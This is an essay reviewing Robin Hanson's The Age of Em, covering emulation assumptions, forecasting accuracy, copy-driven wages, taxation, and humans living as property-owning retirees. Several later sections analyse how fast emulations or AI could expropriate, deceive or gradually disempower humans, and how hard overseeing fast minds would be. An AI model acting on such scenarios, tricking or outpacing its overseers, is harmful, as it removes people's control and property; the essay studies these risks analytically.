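### Assumptions about emulations

Besides low cost, Hanson makes five assumptions about the technology:

- An emulation acts like the person scanned, with the same skills and habits. This is what allows Hanson to apply psychology and sociology, and it means that an emulation can start work without a childhood. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, his original article on the subject, compared the process to porting software: a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it, given a good grasp of the language it is written in.
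- Anyone with blank hardware can copy an emulation, memories included. Factories can then supply labour as well as machines, which is the source of Hanson's predictions about low wages and fast growth. Training also becomes cheap, since a firm can train one worker and copy the result.
- Emulations can run faster or slower than a human brain, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. Speed determines who can work with whom. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, an emulation running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so two such emulations can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other.
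- Nobody can usefully merge minds or redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. This keeps the population recognisably human. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era would be over once engineers could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that he found it particularly hard to see past that point.
- Other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Otherwise there might be little work for emulations to do.

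If a mind is software, it follows almost directly that it can be copied and run at different speeds. The limits on editing and on rival AI are guesses about how slowly science will advance, and they seem much less secure. For the limit on editing to hold, scientists would have to know enough to model every type of brain cell but not enough to rearrange the brain as a whole. Hanson expects this because evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them.

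Alexander pointed out, however, that emulation would remove the main obstacles to brain research. Experimenters could run trials on thousands of identical copies and reload any that they damaged. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, but a researcher running a thousand times faster than a human would have a thousand years or more to study the brain.

### Whether philosophy of mind matters

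Hanson asks only how a society of emulations would work, setting aside whether an emulation is conscious or is the same person as its original. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson only pretends to avoid philosophy of mind. He thinks Hanson tacitly assumes that emulations are as human as his readers, and cites as evidence how little the book says about biological humans. Caplan argued that a truly agnostic author would have given biological humans half the book, and in a shorter assessment on Econlib he estimated their share at about 2%.

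Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said he used the ordinary words for people because he was applying the human sciences, and that attaching a philosophical disclaimer to each one would have made the book hard to read. He expects very little to happen to biological humans during the period, so giving emulated minds only as much space as humans would have made the book very short.

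This answer is good enough for most of the forecasts, because rents and wages depend on what emulations do, and an accurate brain model must behave as if it has feelings whether or not it has any. But behaviour also depends on what people believe about consciousness. The first scans would destroy the brain, so whether anyone volunteers depends partly on whether they expect to wake up afterwards. Voters who think emulations feel nothing may see no reason to give them rights. In 1994 Hanson predicted that many people would believe a machine has feelings if it acts as if it does, but some probably would not, since Caplan already asks why a mere simulation would be conscious. Consciousness matters even more to Hanson's suggestion that most emulations would find their lives good, which can't be true if they aren't conscious.

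### One baseline or a spread of scenarios

Organisations planning for an uncertain future often write several scenarios. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell described futures with and without a sudden rise in oil prices, so that managers would be ready for either. Hanson describes a single scenario in great detail, and says that professional futurists treat this as "taboo". Baum replied that the futurists he knows accept a wide range of approaches and have no reason to reject this one. He thought Hanson's book worked best as an encyclopedia of one possible world, from which other analysts could derive variations.

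Hanson describes a single detailed scenario mainly to give analysts a definite baseline to change. Detail also makes inconsistencies easier to spot. A planner who writes four short sketches may never notice that the cities in one of them would overheat. Detail is also meant to stop readers from thinking of the distant future as a vague paradise or nightmare. The main disadvantage is that a single scenario doesn't show how widely outcomes could vary. For example, emulations might turn out to be either citizens or property, and no baseline lies halfway between the two.

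Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised another danger in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true, a trap that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a scenario contains 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all of them are true is

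0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. This is less damning than it looks. If an error in one claim leaves the chances of the others unchanged, about 90% of the claims, or 18 out of 20, should still be true on average. A reader who wanted to know about cities would usually get a correct answer from a picture that was almost certainly wrong somewhere.

The figure of 18 depends on an error in one claim not making others false. If each claim can be true only when the one before it is, the first error makes every later claim false, and the average number of true claims falls to about eight. Most detailed forecasts are somewhere in between, with groups of claims that share a premise.

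Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em*, marked 23 quotations and judged about 80% of the content wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four quotations that Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from a single dispute, over whether people would copy only docile, robot-like minds. Hanson calculated that without that dispute the figure would have been 31%. The sample is tiny and the count is Hanson's own, but the result is consistent with errors clustering in the book.

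Hanson wants critics to judge the book claim by claim. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked how his hundreds of forecasts would compare with those of tenured social scientists given the same task, if all were scored against what standard theory implies under his premises. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy. Hanson's claims for the scenario as a whole are modest. He gives the exact picture a chance of much less than one in a thousand, but expects his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30% of futures that meet his key assumptions, and at least 10% of all futures. It is hard to say what would count as a useful guide.

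### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In the book, Hanson defends long-range forecasting by citing its record. In a study of about a thousand technology forecasts, even those made 10 to 25 years ahead did significantly better than chance. He also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Its forecasts were about 80% correct for computing and communications and 50% correct for other technology. His oldest example is Watkins, who in 1900 foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world. Alexander went through all 28 of Watkins's predictions and found only eight even somewhat right. The failures included strawberries the size of apples and the extermination of all insects. Alexander added that most of Hanson's other examples were single quantities a few decades ahead, which are far easier to forecast than a whole society.

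The study of a thousand forecasts is also weaker support than it seems. In another article that year, the same team reported statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by the team's model of a random guess. He had searched for evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to learn how far it should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

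Some of the old forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was about 3% too high. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 is harder to check, because it could mean one universal vaccine or merely several widely available ones. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the current trend. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because nobody had definite plans to check the results.

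The best evidence since then comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, analysed predictions 5, 10 and 25 years ahead about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For nuclear weapons forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article on the same data. Border changes were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 even at five years, and specialists had no advantage.

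Those scores are impressive for forecasts made 25 years ahead. However, the researchers had chosen things that change slowly and rarely, and they suspected that many of the questions were easy. For example, a forecaster in 1988 could do fairly well by judging Pakistan more likely than Portugal to become a nuclear power. The results show that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but they cover a period without any break as large as the one Hanson assumes.

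Experts don't even converge on questions about such breaks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought specialists together with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

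Another problem with conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them if the condition never comes true. For example, nobody can check how accurate *The Age of Em* is unless someone builds cheap emulations.

### Whether artificial intelligence comes first

Hanson set out the premise of the 1994 article in a section called "If A.I. Is Hard". Because the brain is so complex, he thought computers might match its raw power well before anyone could write equally intelligent software. Engineers could then port the brain's software to computers, and emulated human minds would still be the most capable workers available. If loyal human-level AI came first, he wrote, the result would be more like everyone owning a hundred skilled slaves, and there would be hardly any point in working. He said his impression that AI is hard came from nine years of research in the field, and admitted that many of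 his colleagues disagreed.

The book supports the impression with a rough estimate. Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, compared with roughly a century for emulation.

Alexander objected that Hanson had preferred informal conversations to published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson had consulted no neuroscientists about emulation and relied instead on a few optimistic futurists. He had cited a study of agricultural research to show that more funding would not speed AI up much. Alexander also argued that engineers have usually built something new before they could copy biology. The first aeroplanes did not flap their wings, and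 in 2016 researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm.

The writer Calum Chace called Hanson's insistence on slow AI dogmatic. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that betting on one order of events is no more dogmatic than betting on the other. Chace also expected a series of imperfect emulations before good ones. Hanson agreed, but thought the early ones would be of little use in most jobs. He noted that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a sober one, but much less valuable at work. This is a good point, but it raises the standard that emulation has to meet, which gives AI more time to arrive first.

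Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em* that his expertise was in what would follow from cheap emulations, and that he claimed less about how likely they were. That is fair for a conditional forecast, but hundreds of pages about the consequences of emulations aren't much use as a guide to action unless emulations have a reasonable chance of happening. Sandberg, who thinks emulation plausible, felt that Hanson had made too little effort to show that it is.

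By 2026 the evidence favours Alexander and Chace. AI systems write working software, help to prove new mathematical theorems and complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours, while nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone emulated one. The typical worker in Hanson's 1994 article was an emulated contract lawyer, and language models already draft contracts. No AI can do every human job, so emulations could still come first. But the estimate of 200 to 400 years looks far too long, and the assumption that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive now seems unlikely.

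Hanson has since argued that his scenario doesn't need emulations to arrive before other advanced AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his unconditional estimate that the book would be a useful guide to 80%, and offered to bet at even odds. Old technologies often survive long after new ones arrive, as walking has survived the car. Computers beat humans at many tasks partly because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same, and emulation would let human minds run on that hardware too. Emulations could then take back jobs that people had lost to AI. Even if they earned only 10% of world income, Hanson thinks much of the book would apply to them. He dismissed as "crazy" the idea that a single team might suddenly invent a system better than humans at almost everything.

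The hardware argument correctly shows that emulations could compete with AI on equal hardware, but it doesn't show that their software would still be better at anything by the time they arrived. Gradual progress in AI could leave emulations with nothing to do just as surely as a sudden invention could. However, AI already helps to trace neurons in brain images, so an early lead for AI might also bring emulation closer.

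If AI does come first, the conclusions that depend on copying and speed mostly still hold. Sandberg thinks the economic arguments are much the same for emulations and AI, because in both cases investors can turn capital almost directly into workers. Human wages would come under similar pressure, firms would still train one system and copy it, and very fast systems that must coordinate closely would still need to be near each other. In 1994, Hanson advised ordinary savers in both cases to own assets and not depend on wages alone.

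Much of what Hanson says about emulated society rests on human psychology, and most of that would not apply to AI systems, which need not sleep, fall in love, hold religious beliefs or trust their copies as people trust their families. Caplan thinks AI systems and emulated minds would differ only modestly in practice, but only because he expects people to emulate the most robot-like workers. If he is right, those parts of the book would be wrong even about emulated minds. Even the idea of a subsistence wage would need rewording, because an AI system that wants nothing for itself has only a rental price, which is paid to its owner.

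## Wages and ownership when workers can be copied

Hanson's best-known prediction is that emulations would earn roughly what it costs to run them. The 1994 article derives this from the choices of one contract lawyer and the people willing to lend to her copies, none of whom wants wages to fall. The prediction covers only pay. Who would receive the income from this cheap labour depends on who owns the computers, land and firms, and whether they can keep them.

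### From one copy to a subsistence wage

Hanson imagined a lawyer who is already an emulation, and someone who offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he assumed that she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of them. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires an income that covers some minimum standard of living. The copy could earn that income by practising law from its first day.

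If lawyers' pay is well above the minimum, a lawyer's copy with no money of its own can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. As long as a copy earns more than it costs, lenders can expect to be repaid with interest, so they will keep offering such loans, and the lawyer has no reason to refuse another copy.

Each extra lawyer lowers pay slightly, because clients have the most valuable work done first and the new lawyer adds less than the one before. Copying stops when the next copy could no longer cover its costs, so in equilibrium the wage equals the cost of a copy, including hardware, energy, cooling and any comforts the copy demands. Thomas Malthus similarly argued in 1798 that ordinary people would multiply until their wages bought little more than necessities. Industrial economies escaped this because output has grown faster than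 population. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) explains that emulations would not escape so easily, because their population could grow as fast as factories make computers.

Copying could push wages down to bare subsistence even though most people would probably refuse such a life for their copies, because only a few need to accept it. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse to make copies who would earn less than $80,000 a year, and the other ten would accept $15,000. In an ordinary labour market, those ten would fill ten jobs, and other lawyers' pay would hardly change. With copying, they and their copies could fill every job, so clients would have no need to pay the other 990 what they ask. There would be more lawyers than before, but most of the original 1,000 would be out of work.

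One willing lawyer isn't quite enough to push wages down, because she could limit her own copies to keep the price up. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. If training a lawyer costs $300,000 and the cost is spread over 10,000 copies, it adds only $30 per copy. The need for a second competitor can add more. If one lawyer would work for $15,000 and the next most willing for $25,000, the first can charge just under $25,000.

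Unusually good lawyers earn more today because they are scarce. A passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on Econlib predicts that most of the usual wage premiums for being smarter or healthier would vanish, since a firm that wants the best lawyer could order another copy. The passage explicitly assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

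### The wage and the wage bill

Suppose, as an invented example, that lawyers earn $90,000 a year and a copy of one costs $15,000 a year in hardware, running costs and loan interest. Each copy brings in $75,000 more than it costs, so lenders finance many more, and the added competition lowers pay. At $40,000 the margin is still $25,000, so copying continues until pay reaches $15,000, a sixth of its original level.

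How many lawyers find work at that wage depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which clients increase their hiring when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, the workforce grows by a factor of

(old wage ÷ new wage)ᵉ

With an elasticity of 1.5, that is 6¹·⁵, or about 14.7. With an elasticity of 0.5 it is about 2.4.

| | Before copying | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.5 |
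|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per lawyer | $90,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Lawyers at work | 1,000 | about 14,700 | about 2,450 |
| Total pay | $90 million | about $220 million | about $37 million |

Total pay rises to about 2.4 times its old level in the first case and falls by about 60% in the second. The elasticity affects total pay and the size of the workforce, but not the fall in the individual wage, which comes from the cost of a copy. Even in the second case, society as a whole is no poorer, since clients get more than twice as much legal work for less than half the money.

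Hanson expects the first case for the economy as a whole. When an audience member at the 2012 Singularity Summit asked after his talk whether falling wages were compatible with rapid growth, Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, answered that the population would increase much faster than wages fell. A common textbook formula gives the same result. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a production function in which, with capital and technology fixed, the wage is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power a − 1, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.6, close to labour's present share of American income, the elasticity of demand for labour is 2.5. In this formula the elasticity is always above 1, so more workers always mean a larger wage bill. But that follows from the form of the formula, and demand in a single profession could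 easily be less elastic, since clients need only so many contracts.

The example also assumes that the cost of hardware stays fixed. If factories couldn't keep up with orders, a computer that would otherwise cost $15,000 a year might rent for $50,000 for a while, and lawyers' pay would stay at $50,000 too. The copies would be no better off, because the extra pay would go to whoever owned the computers.

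Human lawyers would have to match that price, because no client would pay one $90,000 for work that a copy does for $15,000. Humans also need food and housing, which may well cost more than a copy's electricity. Hanson said in 2012 that humans in such an economy could no longer survive on wages. He expected some delay, because new workers take time to learn each job, mostly from colleagues, and early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors should be safe for longer than programmers. If no emulation knew a trade, lenders could still pay for copies to learn it, provided the wage would cover the cost of training.

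### What could keep wages up

Groups of copies might agree not to undercut one another. In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, much as a software company sets a price well above the cost of another download. If one family supplied every lawyer in the example, and the elasticity of demand were 1.5, it would earn most by charging $45,000 a year for each lawyer. About 2,830 members would then be working, and the family would earn about $85 million a year above its costs.

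How much a second family changes this result depends on how the two compete. If they compete on price, each gains by undercutting the other until both charge $15,000. If each instead decides how many copies to train and lets clients bid for them, as in the model Augustin Cournot published in 1838, the price settles at $22,500 with two families and about $16,100 with ten. Hanson expects a few hundred originals to supply most of the workforce, so some trades might have only two or three serious competitors, and pay there could stay well above cost.

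Such families would have trouble keeping their price up. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that no contract within a family enforces itself, and that copies facing deletion would work for less. The family could prevent this if it controlled every computer its members run on, but not if one of them escaped or a thief stole a copy. In the 2012 talk Hanson also imagined "open source" workers who let anybody copy them and do any job for the cost of the hardware. If even one lawyer did this, out of generosity or recklessness, other lawyers could charge more than that only for being better, whatever price they had agreed on.

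Governments could ban or ration copying. Hanson argued in 1994 that, without a world government or strong treaties, a ban in one country would only move the technology to another, and that people would copy in secret even under a world government. By 2012 he thought that only "draconian" worldwide intervention could stop wages from falling. The first emulations might be fairly easy to police, because a human-scale model, at an estimated 10¹⁹ operations a second, would occupy hundreds or thousands of today's best chips, which inspectors could find. An emulation that runs for $15,000 a year would presumably need a much smaller machine, so a ban would be hardest to enforce once copying was cheap enough to affect wages.

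A legal minimum wage also creates an incentive to enslave workers, a problem Hanson raised in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias. When workers earn more than they cost, anyone who can force them to work gains the difference. Domar explained serfdom this way. With a minimum of $60,000 in the example, the owner of a captive copy would gain $45,000 a year. The argument shows that such a law needs enforcement against slavery as well as low pay, but not that the law must fail.

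Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban. With an elasticity of 1.5, a tax of $30,000 a year on each copy would raise pay to $45,000 and bring in about $85 million. Shared among the 1,000 original lawyers, this would give each about $85,000 a year without working, nearly their old salary. The copies would have the same standard of living as without the tax, but there would be far fewer of them. Hanson admitted that, counted per head, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. The tax also fails if clients can hire from a country that doesn't charge it.

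Some customers may prefer a human priest, nurse or singer. Copying would not drive down pay in these jobs, since nobody can copy a biological human. Pay could rise if the people who own the computers became very rich. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that total income grows tenfold and these owners spend 2% of it on services that only humans can give. That spending would equal 20% of today's total income, or about a third of what all workers now earn. The amount depends heavily on the owners' tastes, and emulations who remember being human might satisfy most of those tastes at a fraction of the price. This demand could support some human incomes, but it would not raise the pay of emulations.

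None of these obstacles looks strong enough to reverse the basic result in a competitive market. But they make it more likely that pay would stay somewhat above cost, especially in trades with few suppliers, and would fall more slowly than in the simplest version of the argument.

### Humans as retirees

If emulations earn only enough to cover their costs, most of what clients pay for their work goes to the owners of hardware, power stations and land. At first, those owners would be human. Caplan rejects much of the rest of the scenario, but he agreed with this part on Econlib (2011) and summarized it as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer.) Wages would fall to subsistence for everyone, but humans would also have income from property.

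Hanson compares humans in this world to retirees. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that the economy doubles every month. An investment of $1,000 that grew at the same rate would be worth about $4 million after a year if its owner spent none of it. Even small savings would be enough to live on, provided that they were invested in something that grew with the economy and that the prices of things humans need did not rise just as fast. A reader of Caplan's post raised the second condition, pointing out that land rents could become enormous. Computing would be cheap, but the owners of data centres and factories would compete for the land and electricity that people need for houses and farms, so someone with $4 million might be able to hire many emulated workers and still have trouble paying rent.

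In 1994 Hanson claimed that almost everyone could gain from the change. His example assumed that most humans held about the same mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and that a good part of emulations' wages went to repaying those loans. To spread ownership in this way, he suggested letting people exchange a fraction of their future wages for mutual fund shares while those wages were still worth something. He granted that many people might not bother, and might later demand that politicians fix the mistake. Baum quotes a blunteroutlook from *The Age of Em*, which says that people who own nothing are "likely to starve".

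Many people own almost no assets that help make or run computers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, gives figures for the United States. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to making or running computers.

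These figures concern AI and robots, but they matter just as much if the new workers are emulations. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from property, and all property earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect it to become even more unequal, because richer people save more and can invest in fast-growing private firms that are closed to small investors. Many of Hanson's retirees would therefore have no pension unless a government gave them one.

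### A small risk repeated many times

The retired humans also have to keep their property. In a passage from the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that we refrain from killing retirees and taking their savings partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because we have close ties to them. Emulations who used the same courts and banks as humans, and had human friends and relatives, might leave humans alone for the same reasons. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994, writing that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but would then have to wonder which group was next. He noted that revolts are more common among segregated groups such as slaves, and advised against treating emulations as property or banishing them to remote places.

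Caplan's objection rests on speed. By Hanson's account, emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance in a human year would be around 40%. He didn't give the number of generations, but the figure fits about a hundred:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Over two human years, the longest that Hanson expects the era to last, the same assumptions give about 63%.

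Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he intended. He had called comfortable retirement only "a reasonable hope", and had said that he could tell readers little about what would follow the year or two of the emulation era. Caplan responded that his own argument implied humans would probably be wiped out about one year into the era, and asked whether it was wrong and, if so, why. This was a fair question, since Hanson had weakened his claim without addressing the arithmetic.

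The weak point in this arithmetic is that it treats each generation as an independent draw. Suppose instead that expropriation depends entirely on one lasting fact, such as whether emulations and humans share a legal system, and that the dangerous arrangement has a 0.5% chance of occurring. The total risk is then 0.5% however many generations pass. Real cases would lie between these two extremes. Emulations might also have less turnover than a human society, because the same long-lived minds could stay in charge for centuries of their own time. Seizing land and power stations also takes physical effort, which doesn't speed up a thousandfold just because the planners do.

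A starting figure of 0.5% per generation may be too optimistic. Revolutionary governments in Russia and China took the property of whole classes within a few decades of each other, and other states have seized the wealth of minorities many times. Humans would be a small, idle and very rich minority, and the workers paying their interest would be living at subsistence. Their position would be closer to that of absentee landlords than to that of pensioners, who once did the same jobs as the people now supporting them. Hanson admits that emulations would not expect to become human, but he thinks retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways and so would want the same protection.

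Voting makes the problem harder. If emulations can vote, they can outvote humans on any question, including taxes on human property. If they can't, they are an excluded majority, which Hanson himself thought likely to revolt. Caplan avoids this problem only because he expects people to copy the most docile minds available, and he thinks humans would have little to fear from them.

Baum doubts that emulations would need force to take humans' wealth. He argues that if they are so much more capable than humans and so keen on profit, they could trick, threaten or otherwise entice humans out of it. Humans could hire some emulations as advisers to guard against the rest, but they would have to be able to judge the advice. Someone who reviewed their accounts once a month would be checking about 83 years of work by a manager running at a thousand times human speed. Many investors today lose money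 to advisers who work at the same speed as they do. Baum's scenario therefore seems at least as likely as Caplan's, and it could happen one person at a time, without anyone breaking a law or revolting.

### When nobody needs human labour

Since 2025, researchers have asked a broader version of the same question about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Workers can strike, consumers can spend their wages elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines replaced people in all these roles, people would still have votes and property deeds, but officials and firms would have much less reason to respect them. This could happen through each firm or government choosing the cheaper or faster option, without any machine plotting against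 people.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which humans remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Hanson assumes that his retirees begin in relative disempowerment, and the dispute is about whether they could stay there.

Oil states are the paper's main evidence on government. A ruler who lives on oil revenue needs less tax from citizens and can ignore them, or buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports the claim about influence better than the claim about income, because citizens of Kuwait have little say over their rulers by the standards of rich democracies but live comfortably. Norway built a democracy before it found oil and has kept it. Both countries need human soldiers and officials,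 so neither shows what happens when a government can do without people entirely.

Kulveit and colleagues are also doubtful about redistribution. A state that taxes machines to pay everyone an income keeps people fed, but it then has economic power over them, and they have much less over it. They also don't think that owning capital at the start is enough. They cite Beren Millidge, who observed that England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocracy lost its relative position without any confiscation, though many of its families stayed rich for generations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This objection matters for a forecast about AI, but much less for Hanson's conditional question, which takes cheap emulations as given.

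Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy and more worried about inequality. They argue that once machines do the work, governments could tax heavily without discouraging effort, and they favour a steep, progressive tax on capital. Responding in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht separates their essay's two main claims: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The second could be false even if the first is true. Governments could, for instance, give every citizen shares before wages collapse. This would address the initial distribution of capital, but not the later tendency of large fortunes to grow faster than small ones.

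A capital tax faces the same problem as a tax on copies, and fast growth makes it worse. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this happens within a year, and in an economy that doubles every month, within a month. A country that taxed its emulations to support its citizens could lose most new data centres to other countries in less time than a parliament takes to debate a tax rate.

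Any such tax also requires a state that still answers to humans. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and this one is easy to omit. Trammell and Patel address it by suggesting that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, as well as because they are needed to produce them. They add that AI may give many people destructive abilities, such as making biological weapons. A society might then have to give ordinary people a say even if it no longer needed their work.

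A commenter who identified himself as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied below the essay that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run on machines. He added that if the threat did work, the state would have a strong motive to reduce the number of humans at large. The first point applies fully to emulations, who can't catch a disease. The second seems right for any government that humans no longer control, so people could not safely rely on the threat to protect their pensions. Today's retirees could not win a fight with the working population either. They keep their savings because they vote, the courts protect them, and the people who might rob them are often their own children. Emulated relatives might feel a similar attachment at first, but it could fade, since at a thousand times human speed they would experience about nineteen years between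 a parent's weekly phone calls.

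## Which minds are copied and how they behave

Hanson derives an emulation's wage from theory, but many of his other forecasts start from measurements of people today. When researchers find that a trait is associated with higher output, Hanson concludes that most emulations will have it, because competition among emulations rewards output. He therefore predicts that emulations will tend to be married, religious, conscientious and at their best in the morning.

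Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's forecast about rest. Workers lose about 0.1% of their mental performance for each minute they work and regain about 1% for each minute they rest, so they need breaks for roughly a tenth of the day. This finding has a good chance of carrying over to emulations, because fatigue seems to come from the brain itself, which an emulation reproduces. Hanson infers that firms would divide much of their work into tasks of about an hour and give many of them to "spurs", copies that start rested, finish one short task before they tire, and then end or retire.

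The forecast about early risers is weaker. They may do well today because they are alert when offices and schools open, but a firm running emulations could set the emulations' clocks to any hour. The correlation would then disappear, much as Lucas warned. The cause is also uncertain in many of the other studies Hanson cites.

### From present cities to emulation cities

Hanson's prediction of a few huge cities begins with data on today's cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes using the formula

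Y = kNᵝ

where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as its number of patents, and k is a constant. For patents in American cities they found β to be about 1.27. Doubling the population therefore multiplies patents by 2¹·²⁷, or about 2.4, which is 21% more per person.

The opening of Hanson's chapter on cities, which ScienceGate reproduces, lists other effects of doubling a city's size. Output per person is 10% higher, and each person needs 11% less road and 9% less electrical cable. But crime per person is also 12% higher, and congestion costs are 34% higher. If those rates held while a city grew a thousandfold, output per person would rise about 2.6 times and congestion costs about 19 times, so congestion would eventually cancel the gains. Hanson expects virtual meetings to remove much of that congestion.

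Caplan objected that telecommuting had done little to enlarge cities so far, and that virtual beings would have few social reasons to live near each other. Hanson answered partly by pointing to communication delay. A reply on Overcoming Bias, evidently his, treats communication as a form of transport and delay as part of its cost. This fits the standard theory, since Glaeser's *Introduction* (2010) traces all the benefits of locating close together to savings in transport costs.

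Delay matters more for faster emulations. The 15-kilometre limit for emulations at a thousand times human speed becomes 15,000 kilometres at human speed, which covers most of the Earth. Hanson expects a typical speed of about a thousand times human speed, so his conclusion follows from his assumptions. If most emulations ran at human speed, delay would give them almost no reason to share a city.

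The evidence from the history of telecommuting is mixed. NBER's *Agglomeration Economics* notes that cities have become more important even as transport and communication costs fell. However, when working from home spread after 2020, Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that households and firms moved from the centres of large American cities to their suburbs, though few left the metropolitan area. Better virtual meetings spread those cities out, which gives Caplan some support.

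Baum had objected to Hanson's use of an article on Amazon's data centres. He accepted that emulation cities might be large for similar reasons, but said that this does not follow from the size of Amazon's buildings. He is right, although data centres are worth studying because emulations would live in something like them. The Bettencourt figures are better evidence, but Hanson notes that large cities are more productive partly because they attract better workers. That part of the 10% gain would disappear if every city could order copies of the best workers.

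### Caplan's docile workers

In his first critique on Econlib, Caplan asked why owners wouldn't copy humble workaholics who have little private life and are content to serve. In a later version of the argument, Caplan (2016) expects that most people, and therefore most courts, would not regard emulations as human, and that humans would at first decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Moral and legal barriers aside, he thinks employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know exactly what each worker can do.

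Copying would largely remove that reason. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and threaten later copies with terrible pain if they did less. Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doubts that they would be conscious, so he considers this a good outcome.

The step about information is sound economics. Caplan (2016) pointed out that an owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output must kill 90% of the workforce. A milder problem would arise with strawberry pickers whose limits range from 20 to 40 boxes a day. If the owner can't tell them apart, a quota of 35 would punish some who are already doing their best, while a quota of 20 would let the fastest pickers idle. If every picker is a copy with a limit of 35, a quota of 35 avoids both problems.

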